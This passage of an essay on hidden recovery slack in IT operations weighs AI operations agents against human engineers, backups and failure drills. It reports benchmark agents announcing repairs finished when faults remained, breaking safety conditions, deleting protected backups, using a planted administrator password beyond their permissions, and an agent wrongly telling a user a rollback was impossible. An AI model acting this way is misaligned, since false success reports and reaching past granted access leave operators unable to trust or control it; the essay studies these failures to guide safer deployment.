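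A standard approximation from reliability engineering shows how much frequent testing is worth. Suppose a backup silently breaks λ times a year on average, and the company tests it every T years and repairs it at once. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a test interval on average, so if λT is small, the chance that the backup is broken at a random moment is about

λT / 2

If a backup breaks once in five years and the company tests it once a year, there is a 10% chance it will be useless when needed. With daily tests, the chance is about 0.03%. A simple script can run a daily test, and some companies have had one for decades. But somebody has to write the script for each system, update it and make sure people receive its warnings, which didn't happen at GitLab. An agent could look after such tests for hundreds of systems. No published study seems to have measured how many broken backups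 agents catch this way, so the argument relies on this arithmetic.

Agents could also record dependencies that nobody has documented. Before Musk closed the Sacramento data centre, an agent could have searched Twitter's software for references to it, and would probably have found many of the 70,000. An agent can also investigate every alert at any hour, including the kind that Optus's operations centre barely looked at. Agents are cheap to run, too. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to an hour to repair a broken system, and the average attempt cost between $0.81 and $6.27, depending on the model. At those prices, a company could keep far more spare capacity for investigating problems than it could by hiring people.

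### Faster diagnosis

The best measurements so far concern diagnosis. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that Meta uses to investigate failures in the infrastructure that ranks and recommends content. A lead agent forms hypotheses and sends other agents to test them against logs and measurements. It then reports to the engineers on duty, who choose and carry out the repair. Among incidents with a reliable reviewed outcome, the system found the exact cause in 45% and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. In a recent subset of incidents, it typically produced its first useful hypothesis after seven minutes.

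In parts of Meta where experts had written down their diagnostic methods for the agents, incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when engineers had Diviner's help (95% confidence interval 46% to 58%). Elsewhere the reduction was between zero and 10%. The comparison is observational, so the incidents may also have differed in difficulty or staffing. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the benefit came from what the experts knew. Some of that knowledge had probably been undocumented slack, and introducing the agents gave people a reason to record it.

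Written knowledge helps people too. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites Google's report that a good playbook makes repairs about three times as fast. It also notes that most current operations agents start each incident from scratch and discard what they learn. Diviner is an exception, because its developers use reviewed incidents to propose new diagnostic steps, which the owner of the affected service must approve. Ghosh and colleagues say they have not yet shown that these updates improve later investigations.

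Diviner did best on faults in hardware, networks and infrastructure, finding the exact cause 55% of the time. Measurements often show the cause of these faults directly. Diviner did worst on failures caused by experiments with new features (25%), partly because the records it needed were not in a form it could read. An agent would presumably find even less information about an undocumented protection.

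The Chinese video company Kuaishou has reported larger gains from its own agent. According to *KRCA* (2026), the average time to locate a cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8, and the agent correctly named the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents. That is easier than identifying the exact mechanism, which Meta's reviewers looked for. The earlier average covers a different period, so other improvements may have contributed to the drop. But even if the agent accounts for only half of the 40 minutes saved, that would be valuable slack when an outage is spreading.

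### Repairs that don't last

Repair is harder, and the evidence comes from test systems. Fu and colleagues broke live copies of business and messaging software in 20 ways and ran 3,000 repair attempts with ten combinations of model and agent software. A repair counted only if the service kept working under traffic, the fix lasted, and the agent had changed nothing off limits. The best combination succeeded 64.3% of the time.

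The agents were quick, typically taking their first correct step after 3.3 minutes. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of these still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared the repair finished before the service had recovered. In nearly all the rest, it broke a safety condition, often by continuing to adjust something it had already fixed. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, the agents fixed only some of the faults, and in 549 of these they announced that the job was complete.

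A person who knew nothing about the repair could catch many of these failures by checking whether customers can use the service again, and so could a simple program that sends test orders for the next hour. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system functioned, 80.9% on whether the repair was durable, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. Agents may therefore add to the forgotten leftovers in a system, which are more likely to be a nuisance or a security risk than to happen to work as a backup.

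Few tests compare agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults in a PostgreSQL database and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. That test appeared in July 2026, and newer models would probably narrow the gap.

### Spare hands in an emergency

Agents would be most valuable as emergency capacity when many things fail at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by injecting about sixty faults into a running system over an hour, with around six active at any time. It scored each agent on grouping the alerts, locating the fault and repairing it. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping and locating. The method that repaired the most faults while they were active was a fixed set of rules with no AI model, and it repaired only 2.4% of them. As faults accumulated,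 the agents mostly wrote more reports. One went from about four reports per two-minute turn to 35 but took hardly any more action.

The test was severe, with each fault lasting only four to twelve minutes. It included no human comparison, and an engineer might not have repaired many of the faults either. The agents also ran on cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When Tian and colleagues gave one agent only five faults, it handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though other conditions also differed.

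Agents do much better with one fault at a time. Tian and colleagues report that frontier agents have fixed up to 78.5% of the problems in an earlier test. *SREGym* (2026), which describes that test, reports that agents succeeded in 68–89% of cases after a correct diagnosis and in 22–62% after a wrong one. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without finding the cause. That can end an outage, but the underlying fault may remain and cause another.

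In Railway's hypothetical loss of 10,000 databases, ten engineers would need three weeks to restore them all. Ten thousand agents could start at once, and would cost about $33,000 at $3.28 an attempt, the average for GPT-6 Astra in Incident-Arena. At that model's average failure rate of 41%, about 4,100 agents would fail, and many of those would report success anyway. Restoring a backup is probably easier than the benchmark's tasks, so the actual failure rate might be much lower. The company would still need a reliable way to find the failures, and people to deal with them.

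Agents also depend on capacity at the company that runs the model. In the Incident-Arena tests, Meta's Muse Spark often ran out of time because its provider limited its capacity. In a widespread outage, thousands of companies might need the same few providers at once, just as too many utilities requested the same line crews after Hurricane Sandy.

### Judging people and AI together

An agent that misses many problems can still be useful as a second check. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument in response to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour thinks they should have asked how much safer a person becomes with the AI's help. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

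0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The AI thus cuts the share of hazards missed from 20% to 6%. For a tired person on a night shift who finds only half of the hazards, it cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%. These figures are illustrative, but Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

Radpour expects the problems models miss to be largely unrelated to the ones people miss, because a model doesn't get tired or become used to a danger after months of routine work. This is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so when people and models rely on the same outdated diagram, or when neither has seen the kind of failure in front of them.

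People may also check less carefully when they know an AI is checking too, as with social loafing in human pairs. But if their misses and the AI's stayed independent, the person would have to drop from finding 80% of hazards to finding 33% before the pair did worse than the person had done alone. Deference is more dangerous because it makes their misses overlap. Radpour describes uncritical acceptance of the AI's answer as the worst case. An engineer who reads the agent's diagnosis first is primed by it. A company could ask the engineer to write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's, though this takes time during an outage.

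### Models that make the same mistakes

A company that wants to save staff may use a second AI as the checker, perhaps one from a different developer. This gives less protection than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 350 models had answered multiple-choice questions and rated job applicants' résumés. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

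Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same ones more often than chance. The measure also doesn't show how often both models are wrong. But Kim and colleagues found that shared errors distort the results when one model grades another. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too.

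*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the overlap as a correlation, which can be used in the formula for the effective number of checkers. Ten AI judges chose the better of two answers to a prompt, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The ten judges were five small models, each given two styles of instruction, but the style made no measurable difference to the overlap.

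Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at about 92%. Yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Mistakes in the labels may explain part of this correlation. If a few percent of the labels are wrong, good judges will all be marked wrong for correct answers on the same items, and such items could make up much of the remaining 8%. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the result for the ten small models, but label errors would have a larger effect on the result for accurate models.

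Leading models shared far fewer errors with small ones (a correlation of about 0.07). Combining eleven models of both kinds raised the effective number of independent models to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so more independence did not produce better decisions.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two models that output probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text. The tasks included grading student essays and chatbot replies. When one model, Jev, was confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. The other, Decider, had a similar overlap (86.5%), though it is a modified ordinary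 language model. Here too, some of the agreement could reflect grading conventions that the human raters followed but nobody had explained to the models.

These tasks only loosely resemble operations. Every judge read the same text and gave one verdict, much like an agent approving another agent's proposed change. Agents in a live system can also gather different evidence. One might read the code while another measures how long a login takes, the signal that led Freund to the backdoor in xz. But two agents that search the same outdated wiki could overlap even more than the judges did.

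For two checkers who miss fractions p₁ and p₂, with correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to Radpour's example.

| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.21, as among the ten small-model judges | 10% |
| 0.56, as among the three leading models | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the AI would barely reduce the 20% that the person misses alone. No one seems to have measured this correlation between engineers and agents in operations. It is probably lower than between two leading models, since people learn differently from models and know things that no training data contains. If so, an agent adds more protection when paired with an engineer than with another agent.

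### Teams of agents that check less

Correlated errors would limit what extra agents add even if every agent tried equally hard. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found that agents also check less when they work in a team. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

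With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for the two other models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so capability doesn't predict the size of the gap.

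Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it if they did notice. Each agent tended to finish its own part and leave the whole program to others. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They were less strongly linked to the gap in the news task.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every agent it was responsible for safety. In the sepsis task, naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, brought the average back to about the single agent's level. Adding a written safety specification worked more reliably across models. The study tested only Anthropic's models, on building software and writing consulting proposals. But a company could easily create the same gap in operations by giving backups, storage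 and monitoring to separate agents. One might confirm that the backup file exists and another that the disk has space, without either trying to restore the backup. GitLab's decision to make one person responsible for the durability of its data seems just as sensible for agents.

### Automation that hides other automation's faults

Aviation has used automated systems that monitor and correct one another for decades. The reanalysis by Rayo and colleagues that Woods summarises also found that such systems could hide each other's faults. Some compensated for a faulty system until the aircraft was in an unusual state that the crew found harder to recover from. In operations, an agent might restart a leaking program every hour, so the service would look healthy to a monitoring agent until restarts stopped working.

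When systems meant to protect against failure missed a problem, crews took longer to diagnose it, and false alerts sometimes led crews to take the wrong action. Radpour treats an AI's false alarms as a minor drawback, which seems too optimistic when people have to act within minutes.

Planned redundancy has sometimes behaved like a single point of failure because of connections that were hard to see. Two operations agents from different vendors could have the same weakness if they run on the same model, log in through the same service, or are hosted on the cloud they are supposed to repair. The number of protective systems is therefore a poor measure of how well the infrastructure is protected.

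### Copies and checks beyond the agent's reach

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that in three well-known deletions by agents, the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. One was the deletion at PocketOS. In another, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's own rollback restored it. In the third, in February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted its database and automatic snapshots. AWS support recovered the data a day later from a snapshot that AWS held internally.

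Kaya and colleagues' tests of small AI models on nine database systems show how agents can delete forgotten copies. Protected data was permanently lost in 392 trials, and in 215 of these the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. In one task, the agent was instructed to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. Agents also deleted the copy when they had to free up disk space. A person with the same instructions might have deleted it too, and larger models might have asked first.

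Simple protections worked well. The Cassandra database takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, which made every loss of protected data reversible. When the researchers ran a fixed set of mistakes on four other databases, the vendors' minimum backup procedures recovered all the protected rows. Limiting the agents' permissions stopped them from dropping the backup copy, but on most systems they could still delete individual rows. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents with limited permissions found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table. A copy is therefore safest on storage for which the agent can't obtain credentials.

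The table gives a judgement, based on this evidence, of what agents can add and what a company needs from elsewhere.

| Protection | What agents can plausibly supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to alerts | Most of the watching and early diagnosis | Someone with time to act on it |
| Working backups | Frequent test restores | A simple program that verifies the result |
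| Knowledge of the system | Records of what code, logs and experts reveal | Staff who know what nobody has written down |
| Second check on a change | A cheap extra reader | A different person, or software that measures something else |
| Emergency capacity | Fast diagnosis and routine repairs | Engineers for overlapping or unfamiliar faults |
| Copies of data | Making and listing them | Storage that the agent can't reach |
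| Manual operation | Help with rehearsals | People who stay in practice |

Several entries in the last column require people with time to spare. Agents could free up that time by taking over routine work, but Woods's law of stretched systems suggests that companies will be tempted to use it to take on more work or cut staff. Relying on agents may also erode people's skills, which would make the remaining staff less useful as a backup. A company that introduces agents and keeps its engineers, its disconnected copies and its simple test programs will probably be better protected than before. A company that cuts these to pay for the agents replaces several protections that fail for different reasons with many agents that may all fail for the same reason.

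## How undocumented slack can be found and measured

A company can't decide to keep a protection it doesn't know it has. Most operators already have an inventory of their protections, but it can miss undocumented ones. The payment company's inventory would have listed its nightly backups, spare database and support contract, but none of the things that rescued it.

An inventory lists components, but not the particular failures each one protects against. A scan of every disk would have found the engineer's copy and probably labelled it a duplicate. The copy was valuable because the change that ruined the official backups couldn't reach it, which nobody could tell from the file itself. Other protections aren't components at all, so no equipment list would have included the Patriot crews' habit of restarting their computer, the relationships among Toyota's suppliers, or the power cut in Ghana.

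Asking people to declare what they depend on also leaves gaps. Google's Chubby is an internal service that lets programs agree on which of them is in charge and look up one another's addresses. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) explains that Google reviewed each team's plans before letting it use the shared Chubby servers, but developers often could not predict how people would use their own services. One project kept small records of file uploads in Chubby, which did no harm because few people uploaded anything. Two other services then reused its code for many more users, until their data took up more space than that of all other Chubby clients combined. Moving the data elsewhere took about a year.

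### Causing failures on purpose

Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live system to check that customers didn't notice. It ran during the working day, with engineers standing by. Netflix compared it to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday to check that the spare is inflated and the tools are in the car, and to practise changing a wheel. Netflix's engineers say the program quickly exposed many weaknesses (IEEE Computer Society). Related programs slowed connections or simulated the loss of a whole group of data centres.

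Random shutdowns are good at finding a single server that nothing can replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 500 servers and a program stops five of them at the same moment every working day. Over 250 working days, the program has a 92% chance of stopping any particular server at least once (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). But if the service fails only when two particular servers are down together, the program will stop both at once only about every 50 years. To test for common-cause failures, engineers have to imagine a cause and then choose what to stop together.

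Passing the test can also conceal slack. If a forgotten server takes over the work, the engineers see that customers noticed nothing and move on. They find the server only if they ask what carried the load.

The global version of Google's Chubby service ran on five machines in widely separated places and almost never failed, so developers treated it as if it never would. Burrows describes a system of several hundred machines that began recovery procedures lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new main server, although a typical switch took only seconds. The rare global failures kept causing outages in other services, so Google's engineers began taking global Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when real failures had not used up the downtime its target allowed. These deliberate outages soon revealed which teams depended on it without having planned for its absence.

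Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on setting reliability targets, explains that users build on what a service actually delivers, whatever its owners promise. A target of 99.95% availability allows about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If Chubby, Google's lock service, was down for only five minutes, the other hour was hidden slack for every team that used it. Google removed this slack by taking Chubby down deliberately, so that each team had to build its own protection. A planned outage reveals only the dependencies that cause trouble before it ends. A service that can run for a day on stored data would pass a one-hour test but fail in an outage longer than a day.

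Accidental outages also expose dependencies. In *brownouts reveal system boundaries*, the blogger jyn describes learning that a time-tracking tool relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, only when a Cloudflare outage took the tool down. jyn would like every internet provider to be down for at least 24 hours a year, so that nobody could assume it was always available. That would force customers to make backup plans, but the outages would harm those who hadn't finished them. jyn notes that Google limits its deliberate outages to internal services, because it would lose customers if it took down public ones.

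### Restoring everything

In a full restoration test, engineers rebuild a system from its backups on separate machines and check that people can use it. In *Failure Is Not an Option*, Haney (2015), an engineer at Google, repeats a story from the 1990s about a company near San Francisco whose backup program reported a list of saved files after every run. After a fire, the company found that its tapes contained only the lists, and it went out of business within six months. The story is second-hand, but GitLab's untested backups failed in much the same way.

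The test also shows how long recovery takes. Haney mentions that Google's email service recovered all the data damaged by a faulty software release in 2011, but took three days to do so. Haney's own team had weeks to prepare for a planned shutdown, and five people still needed nine hours to move the company's file servers to another site and test them. Recovery would probably take longer in a disaster that gives less than an hour's warning.

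Restoration tests normally cover only the copies on the official list. Testers might find others by telling the team during a test that the official backups are gone and watching where people look. At the payment company, the engineer would probably have mentioned her copy, and someone could then have decided whether to encrypt it, disconnect it or delete it.

### Declaring people and vendors unavailable

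Google has also tested what happens when people are missing. Its disaster recovery exercises began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. In *Weathering the Unexpected*, Krishnan (2012) describes them as an annual event lasting several days, in which Google breaks live systems and bars key staff, experts and managers from helping.

One exercise simulated an earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters in California. People in other offices could take over, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the earthquake had disabled. The system for approving internal business decisions moved to a new site successfully but was useless there, because all the critical approvers were at headquarters and only they could change who was allowed to approve. During the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than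 100 people found it the next time, and the organisers learned that the call could hold only 40.

An exercise can uncover undocumented slack as well as missing protection. In a simulated power cut, staff at a Google data centre had to buy diesel for the generators without their usual approvers. Nobody there knew where to find the documented emergency spending procedure, but an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. That offer was undocumented slack, and it might have worked if the card's limit was high enough.

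Haney recommends asking the same questions about vendors: what happens if an important one stops operating, and has anyone tested the alternative? An operator can forbid calls to the vendor during an exercise. It can also send a request through the ordinary support channel at night and time the response to estimate roughly how quickly a real one would reach someone who can act. Neither test shows whether that person would break a rule to help.

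Exercises also do less harm than disasters. Krishnan told Network Computing that Google's technical systems came through Hurricane Sandy well, but the storm exposed many gaps in its preparations for people. Employees had flooded homes, family emergencies and no electricity. In an exercise, the absent expert is usually at a nearby desk, and everyone knows the organisers will call for help if something goes badly wrong. Longer absences can reveal different gaps. jyn quotes guidance that banks should keep staff in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year. The guidance is meant to expose fraud, but following it would also expose any weekly task that only the absent person knows how to do.

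### Asking what stopped the loss from growing

Real incidents provide information that exercises cannot. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* reports on a March 2017 workshop in New York and is named after the storm that stranded some participants. About 20 people from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University compared software failures that their engineers had contained.

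In one case, engineers changed the instructions for an automatic update tool to set up a single test server. The tool began applying the change to several hundred servers in stages, and the new version of their web software failed to start. The site slowed down but stayed up. The engineers later found that the update tool was broken on a few servers, so those servers had kept the old version and continued to serve the site.

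An inventory would have recorded those servers as faulty. Netflix's Conformity Monkey program shut down servers that departed from its standards, and a similar program at this company might have removed the protection a day earlier. The engineers discovered the protection only because they asked in their review why the site had survived.

SNAFUcatchers found that post-incident reviews typically last about an hour and concentrate on technical details and the order of events. They rarely consider staffing or pressure to produce, and companies hardly ever compare one incident with another. One participant called the archive of old reports a "write-only memory". Some of the help engineers give one another also leaves little trace. Experts joined a response on their own initiative when they noticed trouble, and other colleagues kept themselves free in case something else broke. Chat messages preserve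 part of this, but companies don't routinely record conversations in person.

SNAFUcatchers use the term *dark debt* for weaknesses that arise from interactions between distant parts of a system and stay invisible until something fails. Hidden slack can arise the same way, as it did with the broken update tool, so examining the parts one by one will miss it too. The workshop discussed only three cases, which the companies chose themselves, so we can't tell from it how common such rescues are.

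A company with many old incident reports can estimate how much its reviewers are missing, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Two people read the same reports separately and list every unplanned protection they find. If one lists n₁, the other n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If the lists contain 12 and 10 protections with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to notice the same dramatic rescues, and neither can find a protection that the reports don't mention.

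### Putting probabilities on human recovery

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely people are to make errors and how likely someone is to catch and correct them. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear plants. One of the best-known methods is THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

One entry in the handbook covers a person who checks someone else's routine work with the help of written material. It gives a probability of 0.1 that the checker will miss an error, with an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction, so the plausible range runs from 0.02 to 0.5. Suppose an operator skips a step in 30 out of 10,000 operations. With this checker, the expected number of uncorrected errors is

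10,000 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 3

This assumes the checker is independent. When one person's failure strongly affects the next person's, THERP replaces a failure probability N with (1 + N)/2. Here that raises the probability to 0.55, so about 16 errors get through instead of three. The analyst's judgement about independence therefore matters more than the operator's exact error rate, and the hospital studies suggest that a written rule requiring independent checks is poor evidence that they are independent. The central value of 0.1 may also be too low. In Westbrook's simulation, experienced nurses checking alone missed 36.8% of the errors, nearly four times the handbook's central value but within its range, although the tasks differ.

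An analyst can include only the checks that somebody has identified, so the analysis leaves out a colleague who happens to glance at a screen. It can still provide indirect evidence of hidden slack. If it predicts 20 uncorrected errors a year and the company finds four, the probabilities may be wrong, the company may be overlooking errors, or someone may be catching them without being asked. A manager could find out which by spending a few days with the people who do the work. The 1983 handbook has no entry for a person checking an AI agent, so using the 0.1 for that would be a guess.

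### An audit before an agent takes over

In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Sayali Patil argues that companies should treat each action by an operations agent as an unplanned failure test. The article describes an agent that restarted a slow service without knowing that other services were at peak load, and caused a wider outage. Patil recommends auditing what every agent can do and setting conditions under which it must wait or ask a person. Patil also warns that AI models make confident mistakes when their map of a system is out of date, so an operator shouldn't rely on an agent to find all the gaps in that map.

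An operator about to hand over a task also needs to know what people have been doing that the agent won't. A short procedure can combine the methods above:

1. **Record unplanned rescues.** For at least three months before the handover, staff write a line whenever something outside the procedure prevents or limits a loss, however small. Two people also search old incident reports separately.
2. **Classify what each rescue depended on.** It may have been someone's attention or knowledge, a copy or spare part, outside help, or simply enough time. The operator marks those that the agent could remove.
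3. **Remove one dependency in a controlled test.** The team blocks access to it without destroying it, on a copy of the system if possible. Removing two at once would make it hard to tell which one mattered.
4. **Measure recovery time.** The clock runs from the failure until customers can use the service again, even if the agent announces success earlier. The team also records how much data it lost.

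The table applies the last three steps to the payment company.

| Rescue | What it depended on | Controlled test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague saw the wrong server name | Someone who could see the screen and had time to look | Plant wrong targets on a copy of the system while the agent works | Share caught before the command runs |
| The engineer found an old copy | A disk that the faulty change couldn't reach | Hide the copy and restore from official backups | Time until payments resume, and data lost |
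| The vendor's engineer stayed on the phone | One person's knowledge and goodwill | Forbid calls to the vendor | Time to rebuild the missing three weeks |

The staff should first do the tests without the agent, because nobody can measure that baseline once the agent has done the work for a year. Repeating the tests every few months would show whether people are losing the ability to take over. No operator seems to have published results from the whole procedure, so we can only infer its value from the separate methods.

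A few drills don't reveal the worst case. If every recovery happens under similar conditions, the chance that the next one takes longer than all of the previous n is 1/(n + 1). After four drills, the next recovery still has a one in five chance of being the slowest yet, and a real emergency is likely to be harder than a drill.

The choice of measure also affects which slack looks important. Paglioni and colleagues point out that engineers have no agreed way to measure a system's return to normal performance. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter, using a small power grid whose operator can prevent only one of two possible blackouts. One has a 10% chance of happening and would leave 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, while the other has a 1% chance and would leave 1,000 megawatt-hours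 unserved.

| Change | Chance of a blackout | Expected unserved energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11.5 MWh |
| Prevent the moderate blackout | 1% | 10 MWh |
| Prevent the severe blackout | 10% | 1.5 MWh |

An operator who has to choose between preventing a moderate blackout and a severe one will choose the moderate one if the goal is to reduce the number of blackouts, but the severe one if it is to reduce the total energy lost. Similarly, if a log only counts rescues, a colleague who catches a small mistake every week will look more valuable than an offline backup that saves the company once in ten years. The log should therefore also estimate how much each rescue saved. Estimates of incident severity need this information too.

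### Tests that cause outages

Failure tests can cause real outages. Krishnan acknowledges that Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Bergan, Bodik and colleagues (2016) argue that recovery systems are often faulty and can spread a small failure from machine to machine until a whole cloud service goes down. A test that triggers a faulty recovery system could cause the same kind of outage.

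Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, describes a test that its engineers scaled back. They had wanted to cut individual machines off from the network while leaving them running, but found that a machine could not easily rejoin their management system after a long absence. Working around this seemed likely to add more risk than it removed, so they did more testing outside the live system and tested separate parts of the failure in the live one.

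Google reviews each test beforehand, requires a plan for reversing it, and has a central team watch for trouble. It also exempts services it already knows would fail, since nothing would be learned from breaking them. Patil's advice about agents also applies to tests, which shouldn't be started when the system is already under strain.

These precautions reduce the danger but don't remove it. For an online shop, the risk is usually worth taking, because the same failure may otherwise happen at three in the morning. Burrows reports that Chubby's code for switching to a new main server, which ran far less often than the rest, had many bugs. Leaving such code untested only delays finding them. The objection is much stronger for an emergency telephone network or a hospital, where a failed test could kill someone. Those operators should test on a copy of the system or talk through the failure,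 and accept that they will miss some of the differences between the copy and the real system.

### Documented slack is easier to cut

Writing down a protection may also help someone get rid of it. A manager who didn't know about the ring binder at Hydro's Belgian plant could not have decided to cancel it. Google's chapter on reliability targets suggests that if a service is doing fine, staff time may be better spent on other priorities. That is sensible when the surplus is real, but it could also lead a manager to cut the attention that was keeping the service reliable. Netflix had a program, Janitor Monkey, that found and disposed of unused resources.

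Leaving slack unrecorded doesn't protect it from accidents, though. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unrecorded copy has a 20% chance each year of disappearing in a clean-up or when its owner leaves. Its chance of surviving five years is then 33%. If recording it lowers that yearly risk to 5% but adds a 10% chance each year that someone deliberately removes it, its five-year chance of survival rises to 46%. Recording stops improving the copy's chances once the risk of deliberate removal passes about 16% a year. An operator under severe pressure to save money could easily be above that.

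The operator can lower the chance of removing a protection it needs by recording what the protection has prevented, giving it an owner, and requiring a recovery test without it before anyone removes it. Some slack will prove unnecessary in that test and should be removed. But people also have to be willing to report the slack they have. The hospital staff who said a free bed was still being cleaned would not have entered it in a list that their managers used to fill beds. SNAFUcatchers similarly note that people reveal more in incident reviews if they don't expect punishment. If an operator uses the first audit to choose which jobs to cut, people will probably report much less slack in the second.

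## What lost slack means for estimates of AI incident severity

People who estimate the severity of AI incidents rarely have a log of rescues showing how much harm a company avoided, and mostly work from the harm that remained after recovery. Their figures therefore include the effect of undocumented recovery layers. If a company loses those layers, the same mistake by an agent will do more harm than past incidents suggest.

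### A model of recovery layers

Suppose a failure would cost a company L if nobody could reverse any of the damage. Let rᵢ be the chance that recovery layer i reverses it, given that every earlier layer has failed. The expected loss that remains is

L × Π(1 − rᵢ)

where Π is an instruction to multiply together the terms for all the layers.

Suppose, for illustration, that a planned backup works 90% of the time. An informal copy works in half of the cases where the backup fails, and the vendor can help in 40% of the cases where both fail. The company's expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3% of L. Without the informal copy and the vendor's help, the same mistake by the agent has an expected loss of 10% of L, 3.3 times as much. The table gives other combinations for an L of $10 million, assuming that removing one layer doesn't change how well the others work.

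| Recovery layers | Share of L that remains | Expected loss per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Backup, informal copy and vendor | 3% | $300,000 |
| Backup and informal copy | 5% | $500,000 |
| Backup and vendor | 6% | $600,000 |
| Backup only | 10% | $1 million |

Fewer mistakes could make up for the difference. Ten incidents a year with all three layers lead to an average of 0.3 total losses a year, and so do three incidents with the backup alone. A company whose agents make 70% fewer serious mistakes than its engineers did would therefore lose about as much as before. But its incidents would be worse on average, and it would get less warning, going through nine reversible incidents before its first total loss instead of about 32.

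The model is crude. It treats each layer as sufficient on its own, but the payment company needed both the old copy and the vendor's engineer. If a company needs both, they both work in only 20% of cases (0.5 × 0.4), and 8% of L remains. The model also leaves out the losses that build up while the company waits for a layer to work.

A worse mistake is to measure each layer separately and multiply the results. The formula holds as long as each rᵢ really is the chance of success after the earlier failures, but a test of the informal copy on an ordinary day shows only how often it works in general. Suppose half of the backup's failures come from a cause that also ruins the copy and leaves the vendor with nothing to restore. The remaining share is then

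0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.065

or 6.5%, more than twice the figure for independent layers. If everything that ruined the backup also ruined the other two, the share would be 10%, and the informal layers would be worth nothing.

### What incident databases record

Most public evidence about severity comes from collections of news reports, which differ on whether an event counts if nobody was harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database includes both "harm" and "near harm", and AIAAIC also accepts events that could have caused harm. The OECD's monitor separates *incidents*, which caused harm, from *hazards*, which could plausibly have led to it.

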